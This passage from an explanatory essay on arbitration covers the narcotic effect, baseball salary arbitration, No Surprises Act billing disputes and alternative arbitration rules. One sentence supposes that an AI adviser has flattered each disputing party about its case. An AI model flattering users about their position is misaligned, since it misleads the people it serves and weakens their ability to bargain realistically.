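AI would probably weaken the narcotic effect further. A party can use a tool such as the American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator to learn what to expect before it ever goes to arbitration, so its knowledge would depend less on past experience of arbitration.

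**Lost bargaining skill.** Parties that rely on an arbitrator get less practice at reaching agreement. Bolton and Katok argue that researchers should compare them with parties that have no arbitrator, since parties without one also change with experience. They cite research on American manufacturing in which experienced bargainers had fewer strikes.

In their main experiment, 50 pairs bargained for 12 rounds, half of the pairs with an arbitrator. Without one, the dispute rate fell from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the last six. With one, it fell from 37% to 22%, a smaller proportional fall but a slightly larger one in percentage points. The players' offers showed a clearer difference. After each dispute, the gap between the two sides' proposals shrank by about nine chips without an arbitrator and by about two with one.

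Bolton and Katok call this slower learning a narcotic effect, but it differs from the one Wirtz described. Even with an arbitrator, a dispute was followed by fewer disputes, not more. The arbitrator seems to have made failing to agree less painful and so given the players less reason to adapt.

Instant AI decisions would probably strengthen this mechanism. Parties who can get a ruling as soon as talks become awkward may never learn what the other side will accept, especially if an AI adviser has already flattered each of them about its case. Letting the same system mediate first might help, but experience with human arbitrators gives some reason for doubt. Campolieti and Riddell (2020), in *Does Mediation-Arbitration Reduce Arbitration Rates?*, found that Ontario's firefighters used arbitration more, relative to the police, after the province introduced a procedure combining mediation and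 arbitration.

If parties returned to arbitration mainly because they had lost their bargaining skills, the effect should last for several rounds, but in British Columbia it mostly disappeared after a year.

**Escaping blame.** A union leader who accepts 4% has to defend the deal to members who wanted 7%. If an arbitrator awards 4%, the leader can blame the arbitrator. Bloom and Cavanagh describe arbitrators as paid "scapegoats". Students in a laboratory have no members to answer to, so Currie and Farber's experiment may have left out this motive.

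A leader in a weak position may want an arbitrator to blame in every round, whether or not the parties have used arbitration before, so the wish to avoid blame does not by itself create a habit. Past use can create one by changing what people expect. After a good award, for instance, members may regard any negotiated deal as a surrender.

AI's effect here is the hardest to predict. A union leader could blame a computer as easily as a person, and an instant decision would spare everyone a long public fight. But both sides must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, so members could ask why their leader let a machine set their pay. Leaders could probably deflect blame more easily if the law imposed AI arbitration than if the parties chose it.

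An online dispute service could test for a narcotic effect without the statistical problems of the New York data. It could take pairs of businesses that trade regularly, offer a random half of the pairs a free first AI decision, and then charge every pair the same price for later disputes. Hostile and friendly pairs would be about equally common in both halves. If the pairs with the free offer asked for more decisions in later disputes, the first use would have caused the difference.

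## Final-offer arbitration in baseball salaries and medical billing

Two large American systems use the final-offer rule, with very different results. Arbitrators set the salaries of 12 Major League Baseball players in 2026, and they made more than 2.2 million decisions in payment disputes between health insurers and doctors or hospitals in 2025. Neither system shows what would have happened under conventional arbitration, but comparing them shows that the rule's results depend heavily on who uses it and what they know.

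### How a panel sets a baseball salary

A baseball player can sign with any club once his contract has ended and he has six years of major league service. Until then he can negotiate only with his own club. Salary arbitration covers players with three to six years of service, as well as "Super Twos", the 22% with the most service time among players with between two and three years.

Budd, Sojourner and Jung (2016), in *Are Voluntary Agreements Better?*, describe how salary arbitration works in baseball. The player and club negotiate after the season ends in October. If they have not agreed by early January, they can file for arbitration, and each proposes a salary for the coming season. They also sign a contract with the salary left blank. At a hearing in February, each side has an hour to present its case and half an hour for rebuttal. The panel considers criteria such as the player's contribution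 to his club in the past season, but it may not hear evidence about either side's finances. It then enters one of the two proposed salaries in the contract, usually within a day.

The panel cannot choose a figure in between, add a bonus or award a second year. This rule is meant to discourage both sides from filing extravagant figures.

The pitcher Calvin Faucher earned $775,500 in 2025 and became eligible for arbitration as a Super Two. He asked for $2.05 million and the Miami Marlins offered $1.8 million. According to AP's *Marlins win arbitration hearing vs pitcher Calvin Faucher* (2026), three arbitrators chose the club's figure a day after hearing the arguments, which still meant that Faucher's pay more than doubled.

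Tarik Skubal, the American League's best pitcher two years running, asked for $32 million, and the Detroit Tigers offered $19 million. According to CBS Sports, this was the widest gap in the system's history. The panel awarded him $32 million. Because the midpoint was $25.5 million, the panel would have had to award him that amount even if it thought he was worth only $26 million.

### Fewer exchanges, more hearings

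Most players never reach a panel. In 2026, according to Spotrac's *2026 MLB Arbitration Exchanged Salary Figures*, all but 18 of 211 eligible players settled with their clubs before the January deadline for exchanging figures. Twelve of the 18 went to a hearing, and theScore's *2026 Major League Baseball Salary Arbitration Winners and Losers* lists eight wins for the players. If each side had an even chance, players would win at least eight of 12 hearings about one year in five, so the result is no sign that the panels favoured them.

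The next table compares 2026 with earlier periods, using Budd and colleagues' yearly counts.

| Years | Pairs exchanging figures, per year | Settled after the exchange | Hearings per year | Hearings won by players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1993 | 103 | 83% | 18 | 45% |
| 1994–1999 | 50 | 82% | 9 | 36% |
| 2000–2005 | 40 | 81% | 8 | 36% |
| 2006–2011 | 44 | 87% | 6 | 40% |
| 2026 | 18 | 33% | 12 | 67% |

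Many clubs now refuse to negotiate a one-year salary once the two sides have exchanged figures, a policy known as "file and trial". This makes the exchange the real deadline for a settlement. The 2026 data fit this policy. Fewer player–club pairs missed the deadline than in 2006–2011, but most of those that did went on to a hearing, and there were twice as many hearings. One year of data is not enough to show that the policy caused this.

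The small size of the disputes also fits. In 2026, Cincinnati and the catcher Tyler Stephenson went to a hearing over a difference of $250,000, on a salary of more than $6.5 million. Across the 12 hearings that year, the gap between the player's figure and the club's averaged 22% of their midpoint. In Budd and colleagues' data, it averaged 33% for all players and clubs that exchanged figures, most of whom settled, and a wider gap made a hearing more likely. Players and clubs as close as those of 2026 would normally have settled if they had kept talking.

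Clubs may refuse to negotiate because they want to discourage inflated figures. Going by Budd and colleagues' averages, final salaries were about 2% below the midpoint of the two figures. As with arbitrators' awards, this doesn't prove that the parties split the difference. But a player who expects to settle at the midpoint has a reason to file a higher figure, and a club removes that reason by refusing to settle.

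"File and trial" encourages baseball players and clubs to negotiate before filing. That order led to more disputes in Dorobiala and colleagues' experiment, yet 94% of eligible baseball players settled in 2026. One difference is that a participant in the experiment had private information about the strength of the claim, while a baseball player and his club argue mostly about public statistics.

### Why baseball talks fail, and what follows a hearing

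*The Causes of Bargaining Failure* (Farmer, Pecorino and Stango, 2004) used baseball to study why talks break down. Two leading explanations are private information and excessive optimism. Optimism looks like the better explanation for baseball, because so much information about performance and pay is public.

Budd and colleagues found some evidence for it. Players who asked for far more than their club offered tended to perform worse the following season than their earlier records predicted. A player may mistake a lucky year for lasting improvement, while a club that has watched many careers expects him to return to normal. Caution, by contrast, encourages settlement. *Final-Offer Arbitration and Risk Aversion in Bargaining* shows that risk aversion on at least one side can explain why more than 80% of baseball negotiations that could go to arbitration settle.

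Budd and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether an imposed salary damages the relationship between player and employer. At a hearing, the player listens while his employer argues that he is not worth what he is asking for. The researchers compared the 242 players who had a hearing between 1988 and 2011 with the 1,182 who exchanged figures and then settled.

They found no clear effect on performance. After allowing for the previous two seasons, players who had a hearing did about 0.12 standard deviations worse, a difference that could be due to chance. But clubs were about twice as likely to trade or release these players before the end of the next season. The rate was 11% for players who settled, and a hearing raised it by about ten percentage points, with an increase of about 15 points for players who won and seven for those who lost.

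Money could explain why clubs part with winners, who cost more than the club wanted to pay. Minnesota traded Dick Woodson, who won the first hearing in 1974, to the richer New York Yankees within three months. Money is a poor explanation for why clubs part with losers, who are paid exactly what the club offered. The hearing may have damaged relations, or bad relations may have caused both the hearing and the departure. Controlling for the gap between the player's and club's figures did not change the result, but that gap is a crude measure of ill feeling. Contract length may also matter, because a settlement can cover several seasons and an award covers only one.

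### Why baseball is an easy case

Several features of baseball make settlement easier. The same 30 clubs deal with one players' union, and together they negotiate the rules of arbitration. Both sides can look up what similar players earn and how well they played. They disagree about a single number and must settle it by a set date. A player has only one salary to dispute each year, so nobody can overload the system with cases.

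These features help both sides make similar predictions about the panel, which should bring their figures closer together. Medical billing has few of these features.

### The No Surprises Act

Before 2022, an American treated at a hospital covered by her insurance could get a separate "surprise" bill from an emergency doctor or radiologist there who had no contract with her insurer. The No Surprises Act, a federal law passed in 2020, limits what she pays to what covered care would have cost her. The insurer and the *provider* (the doctor, hospital or air ambulance company) have to settle the rest between themselves.

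The insurer first makes a payment. If the provider thinks it is too low, the two sides have 30 days to negotiate, and then either may start final-offer arbitration. But providers started 99.9% of the disputes in the first half of 2025, according to *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* by Hoadley, Watts and colleagues.

The law also supplies a benchmark, the *qualifying payment amount*. The US Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis* defines it generally as the insurer's median contracted rate for the same service in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Arbitrators must consider it along with other factors, such as the provider's experience and each side's market share. They may not consider the provider's list prices or the rates paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

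Both sides pay the arbitrator's fee in advance, and the winner gets it back. For a single dispute in 2026, that fee is between $425 and $800. Each side also pays the government a nonrefundable administrative fee, which was $115 until the government cut it to $15 in June 2026. A side that fails to pay or to submit an offer loses by default. After a decision, a provider must wait 90 days before bringing a similar claim against the same insurer.

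Congress seems to have meant the fees, the negotiation period and the 90-day wait to keep disputes rare. Brookings' *Recommendations for implementing the No Surprises Act* lists all three as signs that lawmakers wanted to limit the administrative costs of arbitration.

### Two and a half million disputes

The government expected about 22,000 disputes a year. CMS, the federal agency that publishes the data, reports 1,186,812 in the first half of 2025 and 1,372,563 in the second half in its *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*. The 2025 total is about 116 times the expected number. Hoadley and Watts, in *Spending On IDR Process Pushes No Surprises Act Costs To More Than…*, report another 1.75 million in the first six months of 2026.

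Providers won 88% of the decisions in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the second. Excluding defaults, they won 84% in the second half. The winning offer was above the benchmark in 87% of that period's decisions.

Providers also won with very high offers. Their median winning offer in 2025 was 445% of the benchmark, compared with 105% for insurers. The providers' median was 315% in emergency care and 1,355% in surgery. A tenth of their winning offers were at least 17 times the benchmark, up from at least 12 times in 2024. Hoadley and Watts see no evidence of a limit on how much a provider can ask for and still win.

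Providers say the benchmark is too low. *Flawed Health Affairs Analysis of Surprise Billing Process Relies on Unlawful QPA* (2026), a reply from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), says insurers include "ghost rates" in the calculation and notes that a federal appeals court has found the method unlawful. It also says clerical errors inflate the dollar totals in the public data.

In *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices*, Chartock and Whaley (2025) compared the benchmark with the prices that insurers must now publish. For a common emergency visit of medium severity, the benchmark was slightly below the median negotiated price, but the median arbitration award was higher than 98.5% of negotiated prices. A somewhat higher benchmark would therefore make little difference, at least for this service. Providers could still argue that negotiated prices include a discount given in return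 for a steady supply of the insurer's patients.

### Does it pay to file?

A fee that only the loser pays does little to discourage a doctor who expects to win. Suppose an insurer offers $200 for a visit and the doctor asks for $600. The loser pays the arbitrator's $600 fee, and the doctor pays a $15 government fee whether she wins or loses. If she wins 85% of the time, filing brings in an average of $340 (85% of the extra $400) and costs an average of $105 in fees ($15 plus 15% of $600), for a net gain of $235. If she won only half the time, she would lose an average of $115 by filing.

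The insurer's expected cost in this example is $865, because it will probably have to pay both the extra $400 and the arbitrator. Any settlement between $235 and $865 above its offer would leave both sides better off, which is a very wide contract zone. The insurer would save money even by giving the doctor everything she asked for. It may still refuse, because giving in could raise the price of thousands of other claims.

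Lower fees make smaller claims worth filing. With an 85% chance of winning and the old fee of $115, the doctor had to ask for about $241 more than the insurer offered for filing to be worthwhile. With the new fee, that gap falls to about $124. Sidley's *US Government Finalizes No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Operations Rule* (2026) also predicts that the change will make smaller disputes economical.

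These sums leave out the cost of preparing a case, which the government once estimated at $857 per dispute. A company that files thousands of similar cases can presumably prepare each one for much less.

The lower fee came too late to explain the surge. Filings doubled between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025 while the fee stayed at $115. The high win rate and the size of the awards were much stronger reasons to file.

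### The frequent filers

Ten organisations or their representatives filed about 66% of the disputes in the second half of 2025. The three largest, HaloMD, Team Health and SCP Health, together filed 38%. HaloMD files disputes on behalf of providers but treats no patients itself, and it advertises its success in winning large awards. In 2023 it filed only 1% of the individual claims, but its share of disputes reached 22% in the second quarter of 2025.

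Frequent filers can spread their costs and learn which arguments work and which arbitrators are favorable. Hoadley and Watts found that four of the five provider groups with the most disputes won more than 90% of them in 2025. By contrast, Chartock and Whaley report a win rate of nearly 50% for HCA, a large hospital chain that depends little on surprise billing, so arbitrators evidently do not side with every provider. But winning may also lead groups to file more often, since a group that keeps losing has little reason to continue.

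Winning in arbitration may also lead providers to give up their contracts with insurers. *The No Surprises Act's Surprises* (Barwick, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that provider groups' participation in insurers' networks declined after their first wins in arbitration. Their out-of-network care can then lead to more disputes. This somewhat resembles a narcotic effect, but the groups may simply have learned that arbitration pays better than a contract.

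### Arbitrators and the evidence they prefer

According to CMS, insurers often base their offers on the benchmark, while providers often base theirs on what insurers have paid them in the past, with or without a contract. An arbitrator who finds past payments more convincing will tend to choose the provider's offer.

An arbitrator's previous work may affect this preference. Arbitrators in New York's own system had to consider the 80th percentile of providers' charges, which is usually far above the federal benchmark. Chartock and Whaley identified two firms that had decided cases in that system before working in the federal one. In more than 43,000 federal disputes, these firms chose the provider's offer 96% of the time, compared with 84% for all arbitrators. The firms may have become used to high prices, or they may have received different cases.

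Federal officials told Chartock and Whaley that providers also sent more evidence, "flooding the zone" with paperwork, while insurers often did not submit comparable material.

Arbitrators have a financial reason to favour providers too. They earn a fee for each eligible dispute, and almost all disputes come from providers. Chartock and Whaley model an arbitrator who cares about both accuracy and income. If *x* is the right payment, the arbitrator chooses

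award = x + (1 − α) × f × k / (2α)

Here α is the weight on accuracy, between 0 and 1, *f* is the fee per case, and *k* is the number of extra cases that each additional dollar of generosity attracts. An arbitrator who cares only about accuracy (α = 1) awards *x*. Otherwise the award rises with both *f* and *k*. The model has only one arbitrator, so it leaves out competition between arbitrators. Chartock and Whaley offer only suggestive evidence for the model.

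The way the parties choose an arbitrator could strengthen this incentive. The provider usually proposes one first. The insurer can object, and if they cannot agree, the government picks one at random. In the last quarter of 2025, one arbitration firm, iPRO, ruled for providers in 99.4% of its cases, with a median award of 601% of the benchmark. Another, Medical Evaluators of Texas, ruled for them in 54.5%, with a median of 159%. The firms with the highest provider win rates and awards also received the most cases.

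New Jersey's police arbitrators, by contrast, seemed roughly interchangeable. In medical billing, Watts and Hoadley, in *No Surprises Act Arbitrators Vary Significantly In Their Decision Making Patterns*, estimated that the share of decisions for providers ranged from 19% to 99%, depending on the arbitrator and the year. They had to use the fee in each case to infer which firm had decided it, but the firms' official names, published since then, confirm that the differences are large.

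### Why insurers keep losing

Generous arbitrators can explain why awards are high, but not why providers win so often. In the standard model, each side wins half the time whatever figure the arbitrator favours, because both sides adjust their offers to that figure. If arbitrators favour three times the benchmark, insurers should raise their offers until they win more often.

Chartock and Whaley ran into this problem when they fitted the model to emergency care disputes from one quarter of 2023. Insurers won so rarely that the model fit only if arbitrators' average preferred payment was about 11 times the benchmark. They do not take that figure literally. They also doubt that providers win because they are cautious, since the biggest filers are large companies with access to plenty of capital.

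A simpler explanation is that insurers have not adjusted their offers. In disputes between UnitedHealthcare and Team Health, the insurer often offered exactly the benchmark or nothing. ACEP, which represents the physicians' side, says that insurers submit no offer, or an initial offer of $0 to $1, in more than a third of cases.

Offering zero can make sense for an insurer. If the arbitrator favours twice the benchmark and the provider asks for five times, zero is closer and wins. But if the arbitrator favours three times the benchmark and the provider asks for four and a half, an insurer that offers the benchmark loses because the provider's figure is closer. An offer of twice the benchmark would have won.

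Chartock and Whaley think insurers are probably protesting how the government runs the system. Insurers may also fear that a higher offer would become evidence against them, because providers use past payments to justify their next demands. If so, insurers are accepting losses in individual cases to defend the benchmark, though this would be expensive if providers can also cite the awards as past payments.

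### Settlement before and after filing

Medical billing produces millions of disputes partly because there are so many medical bills. According to an insurers' survey cited by Hoadley and Watts, providers accept the first payment for about 76% of eligible claims, negotiation settles another 18%, and only 6% go to arbitration. That 6% is about the same share as in baseball, where 12 of 211 eligible players went to a hearing. The official data cannot confirm the survey, though, and some providers may accept a low payment only because a dispute is not worth the trouble.

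The two systems differ much more once a case has begun. From 1988 to 2011, 83% of the pairs of players and clubs that exchanged figures still settled. In the second half of 2025, 79% of the billing disputes that arbitrators closed ended in a decision and about 19% were ineligible. That leaves only about 2% for settlements, withdrawals and administrative closures combined.

Medical billing arbitration has worked differently in some states. Virginia's state system handled 252 cases from May 2024 to May 2025, and providers won 45% of them. Over roughly the same period, the federal system received more than 34,000 cases from Virginia. Anthem, an insurer that is suing some of the frequent filers, attributes the difference to the state's safeguards and its guidance to arbitrators. The two systems cover different insurance plans, so the comparison is rough. Texas had more than 500,000 cases in a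 year, but about two-thirds settled during the 30-day negotiation period.

Final-offer arbitration penalizes an unreasonable demand only if the parties have a good idea of what the arbitrator considers reasonable and the other side makes a credible offer. Baseball largely meets both conditions. In federal billing disputes, what counts as a fair price depends heavily on which firm decides the case, and many insurers submit offers they could expect the firm to reject. Providers can therefore ask for several times the usual price and still win, which gives them a reason to file again.

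The 2026 reform made filing cheaper but, according to the National Law Review, did not change the standard for choosing between offers. In October 2026, insurers and employers asked the government to stop approving arbitrators until it adopted stricter standards for them, Hughes (2026) reported in *Insurers, employers urge CMS to pause No Surprises arbiter recertifications*.

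## What is lost when the arbitrator may not compromise

Suppose an insurer offers nothing for an emergency visit, the doctor asks for $1,000 and the evidence supports $400. A final-offer arbitrator who picks the offer closer to that amount would award nothing. If the evidence supported $510, the doctor would get the full $1,000. An arbitrator who always splits the difference would award $500 both times, $100 too much in the first case and $10 too little in the second.

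The final-offer rule is supposed to prevent such cases by making extreme offers risky. Even where it works, the arbitrator has to pick one of the offers when she knows the right figure lies between them. Whether awards get better or worse depends on how much the offers improve.

### Two bad offers

The next table shows what different arbitrators would award in three wage disputes. The last column uses the offer weight of 0.35 that Bazerman and Farber found in their 25 invented disputes.

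| Offers | Appropriate award | Final-offer | Splits the difference | Offer weight of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 10% | 5% | 2% | 6% | 5.4% |
| 2% and 10% | 9% | 10% | 6% | 8.0% |
| 6% and 12% | 4% | 6% | 9% | 5.8% |

With the offers fixed, splitting the difference gives the better award when the right figure lies in the middle half of the range between them (4% to 8% in the first two rows). The final-offer rule does better everywhere else, including when both offers are too high or too low. Since parties tend to place their offers around the award they expect, the right figure will often be in the middle half.

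An arbitrator with a moderate offer weight does better than the final-offer rule in the first row and about as well in the other two. So a modest compromise bias can do less damage than banning compromise, at least until the parties start to exploit it.

Samuelson's *Final-Offer Arbitration Under Incomplete Information* finds that outcomes respond only crudely to the merits when each side has private information, which also counts against the rule. But he expected the rule to cost less to run than a procedure that tries to extract everything the parties know.

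Samuelson's model does not fit every setting. Kong and colleagues point out that it implies the side with the more extreme offer is more likely to win, whereas in New Jersey's police and fire disputes extreme offers lost more often. Medical billing looks closer to the model's prediction, since providers win with very high offers, but a simpler explanation is that many insurers make offers that have no chance of winning.

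### Estimating the right raise

New Jersey switched from final-offer to conventional arbitration in 1996, so real awards under the two systems can be compared, given a standard for what makes an award good. State law directs arbitrators to weigh several criteria, including inflation, comparable pay and the cost to taxpayers. Arbitrators there treat the interests and welfare of the public as the most important criterion. Kong and colleagues define the *ideal raise* as the one that would best serve the public. They cite earlier research in which arbitration awards affected how many crimes the police solved, so a poor award can harm the public.

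Nobody can observe the ideal raise. Kong and colleagues inferred how it varies from the 586 final-offer cases decided before the switch. They used a model like Gibbons's, in which the two sides share one estimate of the ideal raise and the arbitrator combines her own with what she learns from the offers. The calculation works backwards from the records:

1. **From win rates to caution.** Since the more cautious side wins more often, the unions' 63% win rate shows roughly how cautious they were. Employers appeared to be almost indifferent to risk.

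2. **From the gap to accuracy.** Since uncertainty pushes offers apart, the gap in each case, 1.7 percentage points on average, indicates how accurate the parties' and the arbitrator's estimates were.

3. **From the offers to the ideal raise.** Once the researchers knew how far each side had shaded its offer, they could recover the estimate behind it. The variation in these estimates across similar towns shows how much the ideal raise itself varied.

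In a typical case, the ideal raise had an expected value of 7.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The errors in the parties' estimate and in the arbitrator's each had a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points, so the parties and the arbitrator all understood these disputes fairly well.

This method gives a distribution of ideal raises, not the ideal raise for any particular town, but that is enough to simulate cases. Kong and colleagues drew an ideal raise at random, gave the parties and the arbitrator imperfect estimates of it, calculated the award, and measured how far the award was from the ideal. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of the 119 conventional cases from 1996 to 2000, under both rules.

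### Better information but worse awards

| Cases from 1996 to 2000 | Conventional | Final-offer (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the offers | 2.48 points | 0.92 points |
| Precision of the information in the offers | 33% of the final-offer level | 100% |
| Average award | 3.70% | 3.75% |
| Standard deviation of awards | 0.62 points | 0.70 points |
| Average distance from the ideal raise | 0.19 points | 0.35 points |

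To estimate how precise the information was, Kong and colleagues measured how well the offers and the facts of each case explained actual conventional awards. Together, the offers and facts explained half of the variation. In the simulations, this result corresponded to conventional offers giving arbitrators information about a third as precise as offers made under the final-offer rule. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1% to 41%, so arbitrators may have learned almost nothing from conventional offers. Using only the earlier cases in which both sides had expert representatives, the researchers got a lower estimate of 14%.

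Conventional awards still came closer to the ideal, by an average of 0.16 percentage points (95% interval 0.07 to 0.22). Kong and colleagues suggest that one point of an officer's pay is worth roughly $500 a year, so the advantage is worth about $80 a year per officer. That is a small sum, but the average error was almost twice as large under the final-offer rule as under conventional arbitration.

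This is because these arbitrators already had good information of their own. With the typical figures above, an arbitrator free to choose any award would miss the ideal by about 0.27 points after learning from conventional offers and by about 0.22 after learning from final offers, an improvement of only 0.05 points. But if the final offers are 0.92 points apart and she favours their midpoint, having to choose one of them moves her award 0.46 points from that midpoint.

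Which rule does better could depend on the setting. In other simulations, conventional arbitration tended to do better when everyone already knew roughly what the right award was, because there was little left to learn. It also tended to do better when nobody knew much, because the final offers were very far apart. Between these extremes, the final-offer rule sometimes did better. Gabuthy (2014) likewise finds that neither rule is always better when communication with the arbitrator is imperfect.

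The legislature had changed the rule because of a perception that final offers favoured the unions. The simulations support that perception only weakly, with a difference of 0.05 points in the average award.

### Assuming away compromise bias

This is the best available evidence on the quality of awards, but Kong and colleagues assume that a conventional arbitrator awards her best estimate of the ideal raise. She may learn from the offers, but she never moves toward the middle just to please both sides. They are therefore comparing final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration that has no compromise bias.

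A rough calculation suggests that bias would raise the average distance from the ideal in the simulations from 0.19 to about 0.22 points, still well below 0.35 points. Actual conventional awards averaged 0.26 points below the midpoint of the offers. If arbitrators had given the offers an unjustified weight of 0.35, they would have raised the average award by about 0.14 points. Adding a constant error of that size to the simulations produces the 0.22 figure. The error would be larger in cases where one side exaggerated much more than the other.

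The researchers also re-estimated the average ideal raise for 1996 to 2000 from the awards themselves. If every arbitrator in the state had been half a point too generous, the estimated ideal would include that generosity. The study can therefore show which rule gets closer to what informed arbitrators would consider right, but not whether those arbitrators were right.

Two other assumptions seem safer. The model assumes that the union and the employer have the same information, and New Jersey practitioners told the researchers that this was realistic by the time the parties wrote their final offers. The simulations also assume that the same disputes would reach an arbitrator under either rule, which is consistent with how little the number of awards changed after the switch.

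### Several issues in one package

The choice is harder when a contract dispute covers several issues. Suppose the facts support a 4% raise and two extra days of holiday. Management offers 1% and two days, and the union asks for 4% and eight days. Each side is exactly right on one issue and far off on the other.

If the arbitrator decides issue by issue, she can award 4% and two days. If she must choose a whole package, she has to compare how far each one is from that award. A day off is worth about 0.4% of a year's pay, so the union's six extra days are worth 2.4%, while management's raise is three points too low. The union's package is closer, so she chooses it, and the union's members get six days off that the facts don't support.

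The parties would adjust their offers to the rule. In the equilibrium that Powers derived for packages of two issues, each side's offer on each issue differs from the expected award by

¼ × √[2π × (a² + 2rab + b²)]

Here *a* and *b* are the standard deviations of the appropriate awards on the two issues, and *r* is their correlation.

Powers's argument that packages make the parties more reasonable holds when the two issues are equally uncertain. But the formula gives the same distance for both issues even if the right answer on one is nearly certain. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points for wages and 0.5 for holidays (measured as a percentage of pay), with a correlation of 0.5.

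| | Distance from the expected award on wages | On holidays |
|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue | 2.51 points | 0.63 points |
| Whole package | 1.44 points | 1.44 points |

The package rule makes the parties more reasonable about wages but more than twice as demanding about holidays, an issue on which everyone knows roughly what is fair. This partly supports the critics who say packages let parties slip in outrageous demands.

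Powers also argues that packages encourage settlement by making the outcome more variable, but this effect appears to be small. With two equally uncertain issues and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the total value of the award varies about 6% more under the package rule. If the issues are uncorrelated, it varies by the same amount under both rules.

Issue-by-issue selection lets an arbitrator who wants to please both sides choose the union's offer on wages and management's on holidays, whatever the facts, so compromise bias can return in another form. She can also break up a sensible trade. If a union asks for only a 2% raise in exchange for a promise of no layoffs, she might accept the 2% and reject the promise.

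### A neutral proposal as a third option

Other designs change the rule for settling a single number. The next table applies four of them to the same offers, 4% from management and 8% from the union. The parties would make different offers under different rules, so the table shows only how each rule works.

| Rule | Arbitrator favours 5.5% | Favours 7.5% | Favours 9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-offer arbitration | 4% | 8% | 8% |
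| Third option, with a neutral proposal of 6% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| Combined arbitration | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Amended final-offer arbitration | 3% | 11% | 14% |

Iowa's public employers and unions used the third option for decades. *The Interest Arbitration Voluntary Settlement Success Story in the Iowa Public Sector* (Hoh, 2009) describes the procedure under the state's 1974 law. If mediation failed, a neutral fact-finder held a hearing and recommended terms. Parties who rejected them exchanged final offers, which they could not change. On each issue, the arbitrator could choose either side's offer or the fact-finder's recommendation.

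We can extend the standard equilibrium calculation to this rule. Suppose the recommendation is the median of the awards the arbitrator might favour, and she picks whichever of the three figures is closest to the award she does favour. If the parties are risk-neutral and the distribution of those awards is normal, the offers are about 1.5 standard deviations from the median, compared with 1.25 under the ordinary rule. The parties ask for more because a party whose offer loses usually gets the recommendation rather than the other side's offer.

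The awards would still improve, because the arbitrator could choose a sensible middle figure when she favours one. In this calculation, the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the award and her own figure falls from 0.76 to 0.46 standard deviations, and she chooses the recommendation 55% of the time.

Iowa's arbitrators chose the fact-finder's recommendation in more than 80% of cases, according to Hoh. They may have deferred to a colleague who had already studied the dispute, or the fact-finders may have been right. Either way, the fact-finder effectively decided most cases. Fact-finders were free to recommend a compromise, and their recommendations often fell between the parties' positions. If they tended to split the difference, the parties would still have had a reason to exaggerate their positions to the fact-finder.

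Hoh believes the third option helped to keep arbitration rare in Iowa. He had run the state's mediation programme, so he was well informed but not a detached observer. He also credits stable budgets, a short list of negotiable topics and persistent mediators. His own figures cast some doubt on how much the third option mattered. After teachers lost it in the early 1990s, arbitration awards fell from about 5% of bargaining units a year to less than 3%.

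A neutral proposal could make settlement more or less likely. In *Nonbinding Recommendations*, Dickinson and Hunnicutt note that it gives the parties a figure to converge on, but also makes the outcome more predictable, which removes one of a cautious party's reasons to settle. Iowa later dropped the option. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Iowa Code 2017, Section 20.22* (2017), the arbitrator picks the most reasonable of the parties' own final offers on each item.

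### Combined arbitration and double offers

In *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration*, Brams and Merrill describe a combined procedure that lets the arbitrator impose her own figure only when it lies outside the two offers. If her figure lies between them, or if the offers meet or cross, the final-offer rule applies.

This solves the problem of offers that are both too high or both too low. It doesn't help the doctor in the opening example, because $400 lies between zero and $1,000, so she would still get nothing. The procedure relies on the parties never making such offers, and in theory they don't, because both offers should move to the median.

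In Dickinson's experiment, both players should therefore have offered the median of 500, but their offers did not converge and disputes were frequent.

One possible reason is that the players had different expectations of the arbitrator. Brams and Merrill showed that offers can still converge when the parties' expectations differ somewhat, but only if each side knows what the other expects. If their expectations are too far apart, the offers may stay as far apart as under the ordinary rule. Dickinson's players could exchange only numerical offers, so they had no direct way to learn each other's expectations.

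Double-offer arbitration asks each side for two figures. The primary offer is what the party wants, and the secondary offer is closer to an estimate of what the arbitrator would consider fair. The arbitrator compares the parties with a formula that uses both figures. If the formula gives the secondary offers enough weight, and the parties have the same expectations about the arbitrator, those offers should meet and settle the case. This lets a party keep a tough public demand and still admit what it expects.

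*Offer Analysis for the Arbitration Procedure FDOA* (Zeng, Ohnishi and colleagues) shows that, in theory, risk-neutral parties who don't know each other's expectations also make closer offers under this procedure than under ordinary final-offer arbitration. *Bargaining Outcomes with Double-Offer Arbitration* (Dickinson, 2005) compared the procedure with both standard rules in the laboratory. According to *Amended final-offer arbitration over an uncertain value* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2007), laboratory research has generally found no improvement from the proposed alternatives, except for the procedure tested in that paper.

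In another variant, the parties make their offers in turn. In *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, Yildiz lets a party accept the other side's offer. Otherwise, the arbitrator picks the offer that scores best on a standard formula for joint welfare. With rational players, this short procedure leads to the same result as a well-known model in which the parties can exchange offers forever.

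### Amended final-offer arbitration

Despite its name, amended final-offer arbitration does not let anyone revise an offer. The closer offer wins, as usual, but the winner doesn't simply get what it asked for. Instead,

award = 2 × arbitrator's figure − losing offer

If management offers 4%, the union asks for 8% and the arbitrator favours 5.5%, management wins. The union missed the arbitrator's figure by 2.5 points, so the award is set 2.5 points below that figure, at 3%. If the union had asked for 7.5%, it would still have lost, but the award would have been 3.5%.

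The rule is modeled on a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A party's own offer affects whether it wins, but not what it gets if it wins. A party that wins therefore loses nothing by having made a moderate offer, and an extreme offer would leave it worse off if it lost. In theory, both sides offer the award they expect on average, however uncertain they are about the arbitrator.

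*Amended Final Offer Arbitration is Promising* (Deck, Farmer and Zeng, 2004) tested this with 64 students, who worked in pairs to divide $100 of experimental money. A computer acted as the arbitrator. In some sessions it favoured any division with equal probability, and in others either $25 or $75 for a given player. For the first 15 rounds, every pair had to use arbitration. For the next ten, the players could bargain for a minute first, and each lost $15 if they failed to agree.

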